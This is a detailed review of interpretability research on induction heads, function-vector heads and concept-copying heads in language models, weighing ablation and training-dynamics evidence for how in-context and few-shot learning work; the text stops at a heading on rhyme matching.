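In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of the language or from earlier text. If removing a head weakens the general knowledge, the earlier text makes more of a difference, and the gap between token 50 and token 500 widens. This is a weakness of the score, since a model can improve it by becoming worse at something else.

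A further test compared the effect of removing each head with that of the phase change. The researchers measured how a model's loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, then checked whether removing a head shifted the losses in the same direction or the opposite one. Removing an induction head shifted them in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change. This links the heads to the whole pattern of changed predictions, not only to the score.

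Attention-only models are well suited to ablation because their output, apart from a rescaling step, is the sum of one contribution from each head and one from the current token alone. The current token's contribution cannot use earlier text, so all in-context learning must come through the heads. If the attention patterns are held fixed, removing a head is nearly the same as subtracting its contribution from the output.

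Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP even if the head itself did nothing important for in-context learning. Ablation can also understate a head's importance. An MLP might use information from two heads but work nearly as well with one, so removing either head alone would make it look unimportant. For small attention-only models, the researchers conclude that in-context learning comes mainly from induction heads. For models with MLPs, they treat the ablations as only suggestive evidence that these heads account for most of it.

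A few heads did not fit the pattern. In the six-layer attention-only model, one head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, yet removing it also appeared to reverse the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. The researchers could not explain either case.

The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to ablate, and each run takes more compute. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. The 40-layer model has 1,600 heads, and each ablation meant running the model on 10,000 passages. The 2022 study's causal evidence therefore covers only models with up to six layers, though other researchers have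 since ablated heads in larger models while testing few-shot learning.

### Three heads in a 40-layer model

In large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads that did more than literal copying. They describe three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, all of which pass the test on repeated random tokens.

| Head | Layer, out of 40 | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
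| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 in the paper's table, 26 in its text | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The paper gives two different layers for the pattern-matching head, and the published version does not resolve the discrepancy.

On the Harry Potter passage, the literal copying head attended to earlier occurrences of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" and promoted the same continuations. When the researchers repeated the opening sentences at the end, it copied those too.

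The 2022 study tested the translation head on a sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German. As the model reads the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation comes next. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in step with the translation but jumps where the word order differs. Even when the head attends to the right place, it does not always directly raise the score of the correct translated word, which fits with its low copying score. Overall, its direct effect still favoured the correct translation.

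For the pattern-matching head, they generated lines of two words followed by a colon and a number. The number depends on the categories of the words:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

"April frog" has the label 0 and "purple frog" has the label 2. To copy the right label at each colon, the head has to attend to an earlier line of the same type. On a range of such problems, it put about 65% of its attention on correct positions.

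The head does more than match exact tokens. The current token is always a colon, so a head that matched only that token would attend equally to every earlier label and be right about a quarter of the time. A head that also matched the word before the colon, such as "frog", would be right about half the time, because some lines ending in "frog" begin with a month and others with a colour. The real head often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to the wrong type. From "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird".

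These examples make the wider hypothesis plausible, but they do not show how common such heads are, because the researchers hand-picked them. The researchers also did not remove the heads to see whether translation or pattern matching got worse, so the model might perform both tasks mainly by other means. Later studies examined matching by meaning more systematically.

In the LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood Research points out that "induction head" refers both to the two-layer circuit and to the behaviour on repeated random tokens that defines such heads in large models. A head in a large model might do complicated things with ordinary text and copy random tokens only because nothing else is useful there. On this view, the translation head's ability to copy random tokens is no evidence that it translates by the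 simple two-head mechanism. Olsson and colleagues similarly suggest that such a head may run a more general algorithm that reduces to copying when the text repeats, much as translating English into English would.

### From a known mechanism to large models

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. They search the earlier text for a similar case and predict what came next in that case. Longer text gives them more cases to choose from, so they should help more at later positions, which is what the in-context learning score measures. In small attention-only models, researchers can identify this mechanism from the weights alone.

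For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues argue by elimination that induction heads account for the large gain in in-context learning. The only other candidates they can find are simpler copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens without checking what came before them. One-layer models also have these heads but don't show the large gain.

This reasoning is convincing for very small models, but it depends on having a nearly complete list of what the heads do, which no one had for models with MLPs. The researchers could only hypothesise that induction heads in large models use the same basic operation on richer information, matching several tokens or a meaning rather than a single token. The argument also shows only that a head which copies from earlier cases must sometimes help, not whether it accounts for 5% of in-context learning or 95%.

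The sixth argument, from continuity, extends the findings on small models to large ones. Every model with more than one layer goes through a phase change, forms induction heads and ends up with a similar score, and their losses follow similar paths during training. No measurement shows the cause of in-context learning changing between a two-layer model and a 40-layer one, and the researchers take this as evidence that it stays the same.

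One answer is that the measurements may miss such a change. The score adds up everything that helps with later tokens, and prefix matching detects one kind of head, so neither would reveal a new mechanism that took over part of the work. Olsson and colleagues also found that models with more than 16 layers had a few heads, absent from small models, that scored well on prefix matching but *negatively* on copying. These heads find the token that followed the current one last time and lower its score. They do not count as induction heads, but the researchers' curves showing when induction heads form plot only prefix matching, so these heads would look like induction heads there.

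### How the researchers rated their own evidence

Olsson and colleagues rated each argument by the strength and type of its evidence. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads contribute *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared timing | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
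| Smeared keys | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablation | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Example heads | none | none | plausibility |
| Known mechanism | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Continuity | none | none | analogy |
| **Overall** | **strong, causal** | **medium, causal** | **medium, correlational** |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning as strong and causal in both series of small models. It rates the evidence in large models as medium, and that evidence is partly correlational and partly mechanistic.

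The overall rating for each column is that of its best argument. In large models, the "medium" for the majority claim therefore comes entirely from shared timing, which seems generous given that those models had only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The other entries in the column support the idea that induction heads *could* account for most in-context learning, but none of them measures how much they do account for. The ratings for small attention-only models are easier to defend, because ablation, weight-reading and the change in architecture all support them.

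### Other heads that form at the same time

An induction circuit needs one head to use the output of another, so the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Other combinations of heads would then form alongside induction heads. Olsson and colleagues regard this as the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis, especially in large models, which have more heads available for other purposes. In models above some size, the other combinations might together account for more in-context learning than induction heads do.

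The experiments in small models do not settle this. A two-layer attention-only model has little room for other mechanisms, so finding that induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning there is limited evidence about a model with 40 layers and 1,600 heads. The smeared-key result helps somewhat, because a one-layer model with smeared keys gains in-context learning without combining heads across layers. But this shows only that a model can get the gain without the other combinations, and a large model may still use them.

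Some later evidence fits the alternative. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several types of head through the training of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models. In most of the models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, much as in the 2022 study. Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name in a sentence and copy it, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Two other types appeared over a similar period: copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a repeated token that the model already expects strongly, and successor heads, which map a token to the next in a sequence, such as "Thursday" to "Friday".

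At least two of these types depend on what the prompt contains, so induction heads were not the only heads using context to appear at that stage. But induction heads support the same name-completion task as the name-mover heads, so some of the later heads may build on them. The dates are also rough, because the Pythia snapshots nearest the change come at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues measured heads that matter for particular tasks, but did not measure how much each type contributes to the in-context learning score.

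A reply under *some common confusion about induction heads* describes another experiment, on the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers replaced the distant part of the text with unrelated text, but only in the input to one head, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on the distant text even though they scored low on the standard tests for induction heads, so those tests miss some of the heads that use context. It was unclear what these heads were doing, but they may perform a kind of induction that appears only in natural text.

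### Why does the score hardly change with size?

After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have nearly the same in-context learning score, about 0.4 nats, and more training does not raise it. Olsson and colleagues had expected larger models to do better, and they list the similar scores among their unexplained results.

The choice of token positions does not explain the small differences between models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also compares various earlier positions with the last token of the full context, number 8,192, instead of token 500. The differences stayed small, and for some choices the smaller models did slightly better.

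Larger models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. After that, all the models improve by a similar amount. In an invented example, a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at token 50 to 3.0 at token 500, while a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both models score 0.4, although the large model's loss is 1 nat lower at each point.

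The same 0.4 nats may be harder to gain from a lower starting loss. A large model has already used the easy information, so improving further may require more sophisticated processing. The same applies as a single model trains. Its loss at token 50 keeps falling long after the phase change, so its loss at token 500 must fall equally fast to keep the gap at 0.4 nats. New mechanisms could be producing this later improvement while the score stays flat. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training. They have no explanation for why the growing ability and the growing difficulty balance so closely.

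The constant score therefore supports the continuity argument less than it seems to. It would be constant if small and large models used the same mechanism, but also if large models had added other mechanisms to keep up with a harder task. The score also leaves out whatever large models gain from the first few tokens of a prompt. The researchers suggest that some of this early advantage comes from knowing more about the world, which lets a model infer a great deal from a short opening. If such inference counts as in-context learning, even a complete explanation of the score would miss the part where large models differ most from small ones.

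## Do induction heads account for few-shot learning in large models?

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models, and they measured token loss instead of few-shot accuracy. Other researchers have since ablated heads in models with billions of parameters and measured few-shot accuracy. The first results seemed to confirm that induction heads were essential. Later work distinguished induction heads from a second kind of head and found that induction heads matter most when the answer is already in the prompt, and much less when the model has to produce an answer that isn't there.

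### Early ablations in large models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Testing the removal of each head separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients, which show how sensitive the loss on the correct answer is to the head's output. They then removed the least important heads in steps of 10% and measured accuracy on 14 language benchmarks, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

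A small set of heads, from about the middle layer upwards, scored well on prefix matching and tended to be among the important ones. Removing the least important 20% of heads barely lowered the model's total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only after 40% had been removed. But Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads alone. The importance rankings with and without examples were also correlated (at 0.37 to 0.39), so some of the important heads probably do things unrelated to learning from examples.

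Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this directly on Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and ablated the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama). As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

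Some of their tasks used made-up labels, so the models could not rely on knowledge from training. In the repetition task, sequences like "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random sequences have the label "Bar". In the centre-embedding task, "Foo" marks sequences like "X B V B X". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". These are Llama's accuracies with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%:

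| Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

On ordinary language tasks, removing the induction heads brought accuracy with examples close to accuracy without them.

Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention. They left the heads running but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. When they blocked 3% of heads, Llama lost 32.6 points on the repetition task, compared with 39.8 when they disabled the heads altogether. On word pairs it lost 17.2 points, compared with 30.0. The induction pattern therefore accounts for most of the damage on repetition and a little over half of it on word pairs. Some of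 the heads they had selected for induction were probably doing something else as well.

### Finding function-vector heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for function-vector heads, which carry information about the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word".

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
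2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, and average over prompts and tasks.

For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The average comes from prompts about many different words, so it cannot contain much information about this particular answer. If it helps, it most likely does so by conveying the task.

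In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the highest scores. They summed these heads' average outputs on a task to get the task's function vector, then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they estimate how much of its few-shot ability the vector can restore. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences about what a word means, which GPT-J completed with the antonym 46% to 68% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the vector.

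Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers later computations instead of supplying the answer directly.

At the last token, function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads may well do the same, because the last token is usually a separator such as a colon, and each earlier answer followed the same separator. The two kinds of head are therefore easy to confuse, but some function-vector heads did not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

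Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how the examples in a prompt combine into one function vector. They extracted a separate vector for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the question. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Some examples are ambiguous, such as a capitalisation example whose input already has a capital letter, which fits copying just as well. The function-vector heads attended more to examples that identified the task, and this preference grew stronger when the examples could draw on information from earlier ones.

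### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave each head an induction score and a function-vector score, then took the top 2% of heads on each. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that overlap is one to three of the roughly 20 heads in each group.

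The induction and function-vector scores are nonetheless related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked equally high on the function-vector score. Ablating the top induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt first ablated 1% to 20% of heads without accounting for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results, but removing function-vector heads lowered it even more. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, possibly because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

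They then repeated the ablations, but when removing induction heads, they spared any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

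They identified the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so they did not choose the heads for their performance on the test tasks. The results were similar when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another head chosen at random.

However, the exclusion protects only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so removing the top 20% of function-vector heads also removes many with fairly high induction scores. In the opposite test, the spared function-vector heads can still do some induction. The experiments show convincingly that a high induction score is a poor predictor of which heads few-shot learning depends on, but they cannot rule out that some induction contributes.

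The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier study, because induction heads are much better suited to copying a label than to producing a new word. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right label always comes from a small set, and a model can copy it from a similar example. In many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt took from Todd and colleagues, the answer need not appear anywhere in the prompt.

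Function vectors do not explain every model equally well either. Yin and Steinhardt found low function-vector scores in Llama 2. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, adding the function vector did not restore most of the accuracy the model lost when they shuffled the examples' answers.

### Why token loss gives a different picture

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the ranking of the two kinds of heads reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. This result fits poorly with the 2022 ablations of small models, but those removed one head at a time and held the attention weights fixed.

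Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three newer models and then looked at individual positions. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second was a depth-grown model, which starts training with four layers and gains more by copying existing ones. The copies then train separately. The third was a looped model, which runs the same block of eight layers twice in each pass. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

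They removed 9% of the heads and measured how much the loss rose at each position of a 4,096-token text. Beyond the first few tokens, the harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. Late in the text, induction heads were more important than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads were still more important in the ordinary model.

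The token-loss difference can hide a head's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.15 at token 500. Removing the function-vector heads leaves the difference between the two positions unchanged, while removing the induction heads reduces it by 0.10. The score would reflect only the induction heads, even though the function-vector heads lowered the loss more at both positions.

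How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. When more heads were removed, losing induction heads harmed few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, though removing function-vector heads still did more harm in all three. The grown model's greater reliance may be partly because its training copied layers, including their induction heads. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first round of copying.

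### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

A model might need induction heads earlier in training even if it can do few-shot tasks without them once trained. Yin and Steinhardt followed the seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, or 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads formed and kept rising long afterwards.

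Early in training, many of the heads that became function-vector heads had induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction may be a step towards learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention now serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot performance a lot. However, their preferred explanation does not account for some function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

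Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether the first stage was necessary, which cannot be learned from watching heads change. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, they trained models with little incentive to copy. Their method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the context. In the sequence A B C A B, the loss omits the final B because "A B" has appeared before, but includes the second A because "C A" is new. Every token stays in the model's input, but predicting the second token of a repeated pair does not reduce the loss.

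They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. At step 5,000, the Hapax model correctly predicted the next token of a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference (93.5%), so the drop came from which tokens they excluded. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, but only one did in the Hapax model.

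Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Abstractive tasks require the model to produce an answer, such as a country's capital, instead of picking it out of the input. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, so they also ran a version that kept it out of the examples. They repeated the comparison with larger models.

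| Model size | Correct answer among the examples? | Normal training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Sometimes | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion | Never | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion | Sometimes | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion | Never | 18.4% | 30.3% |

Few-shot ability therefore persisted despite a large reduction in copying, and in the billion-parameter models it appeared at about the same time with either kind of training. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and remained important for its accuracy. As expected, accuracy fell sharply on extractive tasks, in which the model picks the answer out of the input, dropping from 94.9% to 19.1% when the task was to pick the first of three items.

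Hapax doesn't necessarily make models better at learning from examples, because its training rule removes a reward for copying but can also teach a model to avoid the tokens it would have copied. Whenever the current token has appeared before, the tokens that followed it then are never the right answer at a position that counts toward the loss. The model can therefore learn to avoid them, and six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads did lower the score of the token that followed last time. In a few-shot prompt, the earlier answers all follow the same separator, so avoiding them helps when the correct answer is never among them and hurts when it often is. Results on the sentiment task fit this explanation. When the examples excluded the correct answer, the smaller Hapax model scored 36.8% and the normal model scored 2.7%. When the examples could include it, the Hapax model scored 17.4%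 and the normal model scored 64.6%.

The Hapax model also kept some ability to copy, which might have been enough to help function-vector heads form. A stricter version excluded pairs of similar tokens as well as exact repeats, leaving the model almost unable to copy. That model averaged 12.8% accuracy when the examples excluded the answer, slightly below the normal model's 15.1%. But this version excluded 52.5% of the tokens, so the model lost much of its ordinary training too. The main results come from one training run per method, although two more runs with different random seeds showed similar patterns.

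Together, the experiments make it unlikely that few-shot learning requires many strong induction heads to appear abruptly, but they don't show whether it requires a small amount of induction.

The Hapax models also help explain the gap between few-shot accuracy and token loss. In the normal model, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, while in the Hapax model it got worse even as few-shot ability developed. The jump in the normal model disappeared when Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only at positions where copying could not give the right token. Nearly a third of the training tokens complete a repeated pair, so the usual score mostly reflects copying.

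Suppressing induction heads directly has been less effective than giving models another way to copy. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the prefix-matching pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they repeatedly reset strong induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model, it formed three times as many. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a built-in component for copying. On a test sequence of 128 tokens, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Both sets of results suggest that induction heads form because copying helps predict text, and that models develop fewer of them when they can copy by other means.

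### Recalling a list in order

Induction heads should matter most when the task is to reproduce what came next. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested this in versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured how the probability of each of the other words varied with its distance from the repeated word's first occurrence. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders so that associations between particular words would cancel out.

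In most of the models, the most likely next word was the one that had followed the repeated word's first occurrence. Removing induction heads reduced this preference, sometimes almost to nothing, while removing random heads usually increased it. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the probability of that word was 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. In Qwen it fell from 0.42% to 0.02%. The starting probabilities were low, perhaps because one repeated word is weak evidence that a random list is starting again. Llama showed almost no preference to begin with.

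Bajaj and colleagues also ran a few-shot version, in which the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Llama and Qwen could do this, and removing induction heads hurt their performance more than removing random heads. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task even when intact. The heads' basic operation solves this few-shot task, so the result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results on tasks that require new answers.

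### What ablation can miss

Removing a group of heads measures only their combined effect, which can be misleading, as Wang (2026) showed in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is more than 7", and a fifth pair for the model to label. In three Pythia models, Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the examples' labels and tested whether each one supported or opposed the correct answer.

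Every model had both supporting and opposing heads. For one set of rules in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so testing only the whole group would have suggested that these heads did not matter. Across all the models and rules, removing just the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models were not good at this task (the 410-million-parameter model rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing gives about 50%), so the balance might differ on tasks that a model has mastered. A head's role also depends on the task, since the heads that opposed the correct answer here supported it when the task was to produce antonyms.

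The result also depends on what replaces a head's output. When Wang set the supporting heads' outputs to zero, accuracy fell for every model and set of rules, but with average outputs instead, it fell for one family of rules and rose for the other. An average can also preserve the information a researcher means to remove. For example, averaging the outputs of function-vector heads over prompts from a single task gives that task's function vector, so using this average as the replacement would leave the task information in place. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this by averaging over ordinary text, and Yin and Steinhardt by averaging over many tasks.

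Later parts of a model can also compensate for a missing head. If removing a head lowers the correct answer's score by 1.0 and later heads add back 0.7, the ablation shows an effect of only 0.3. This could make induction heads look less important than they are in an intact model, especially if other heads can do the same copying. But compensation could explain Yin and Steinhardt's results only if it were much stronger for induction heads than for function-vector heads, and stronger in larger models.

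Induction heads are also only the second half of a circuit that begins with previous-token heads. Şahin and colleagues found that removing just two previous-token heads from the normally trained billion-parameter model brought accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax models were less sensitive. Heads other than induction heads can also use the output of previous-token heads. A function-vector head, for example, might use it to find the answer that follows each separator. Few-shot learning could therefore depend heavily on previous-token heads even where the model can do without induction heads.

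## Do induction heads match meanings as well as exact tokens?

Olsson and colleagues write exact induction as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Their hypothesis depends on a looser kind, [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* is similar to A and B* is similar to B. For example, if a text contains "the cat" and later, in a French translation, "le", the head should match "le" with "the", attend to the next word, "cat", and raise the probability of "chat".

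This claim has three parts, and each could be true without the others:

- **Loose matching:** the head finds an earlier case that is only similar to the present one.
- **Loose copying:** the head promotes something similar to what it found, such as a translation.
- **Shared heads:** the heads that do this are the same ones that copy random tokens.

The three hand-picked heads from 2022 only make the claim plausible. Better evidence would come from searching a whole model for such heads and showing that ablating them damages tasks involving meaning but not exact copying. That evidence would also have to rule out exact copying as the explanation. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models random walks on a graph and found that the models' internal vectors came to reflect the graph, which looked like learning new meanings from the prompt. According to *In-context learning of representations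 can be explained by induction circuits*, ordinary induction circuits can fully explain the models' performance on this task, and ablating the heads in those circuits substantially reduces performance.

### Heads that recall a related word

In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find such heads systematically. They looked for heads that attend to one word and promote another word related to it. In a phrase like "a nice pen", such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the score of "nice".

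Researchers tested the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on paragraphs with annotated relations. When a head attended mainly to one word of a related pair, they measured what share of its boost to earlier tokens went to the other word. For subject–verb and verb–object pairs, the best heads' share reached almost 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 for an arbitrary word in place of the related one. Between 5 and 15 heads responded to each of seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for".

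These "semantic induction heads" show that a head can promote a token other than the one it attends to. But the test does not require the head to match the current context to an earlier one, so it provides no evidence of loose matching. In a separate model the team trained from scratch, some heads began to encode these relations at about the time the model started giving correct few-shot answers. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in few-shot learning, but they did not ablate any heads, so their evidence is correlational.

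### Copying whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used interventions to separate heads that copy tokens from heads that copy words. Some tokenizers split "waxwing", a kind of bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their test works like this:

1. Build a prompt from random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w".
2. Record a head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
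3. Insert that output at the same position in a prompt whose first half contains different tokens.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w", the next token. If its output also promotes "ax", the token after that, it probably carries the whole word. The effect on "ax" gives the head's concept-copying score. The token-copying score comes from a similar test that replaces the word with random tokens and measures the effect on the next token. As a check, the researchers also measured the effect on the token after next when the tokens were random. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the concept heads were not simply copying several tokens at once.

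Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a multi-token word. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token and concept heads attend to its last, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

Even the top concept head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the probability of the later token by only about 0.1 percentage points. The stronger evidence comes from ablating many heads together. The researchers gave models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with each word's translation, synonym or antonym, and asked for the last item. In other prompts, the second list repeated the first exactly, and the items were either English words or random tokens.

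| Task in Llama 2 | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or as whole words. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved or dropped some phrases. Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line, but the other models' versions of the code were wrong.

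The two kinds of head are less distinct in OLMo 2 and Pythia. Removing concept heads from OLMo 2 also made it worse at copying random tokens. Removing token heads from Pythia also made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated in Pythia, which trained on far less text than the other models.

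These results are much stronger evidence that heads copy meanings than that they match them. The random tokens before "waxwing" repeat exactly, so exact matching would be enough, and in the lists a head could find the right earlier word by matching its number. The results also suggest that the same heads don't generally copy both tokens and concepts, since the scores for the two were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models. A few heads did both, however, and some of OLMo's concept heads had copied tokens earlier in training.

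### How concept heads differ from function-vector heads

Feucht and colleagues found that, in translation, concept heads mostly carry information about which word to translate, while function-vector heads mostly carry information about which language to use. They took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one switched the output from Russian to English but left the word's meaning unchanged.

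The contrast depends on the languages. Function-vector heads did not switch the output to Italian in the Spanish–Italian experiment, and they worked best for the set of languages where concept heads worked worst. The two groups also partly overlap. In both Llama models, the same head ranked first on both measures, although the measures were only weakly correlated overall. Removing either group harms translation, because translation requires both kinds of information.

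The distinction between token and concept induction heads limits what earlier ablations can show. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching, which favours token heads. Feucht and colleagues read Yin and Steinhardt's result as evidence that few-shot learning depends little on token heads, which leaves open how much it depends on concept heads.

### Matching a rhyme

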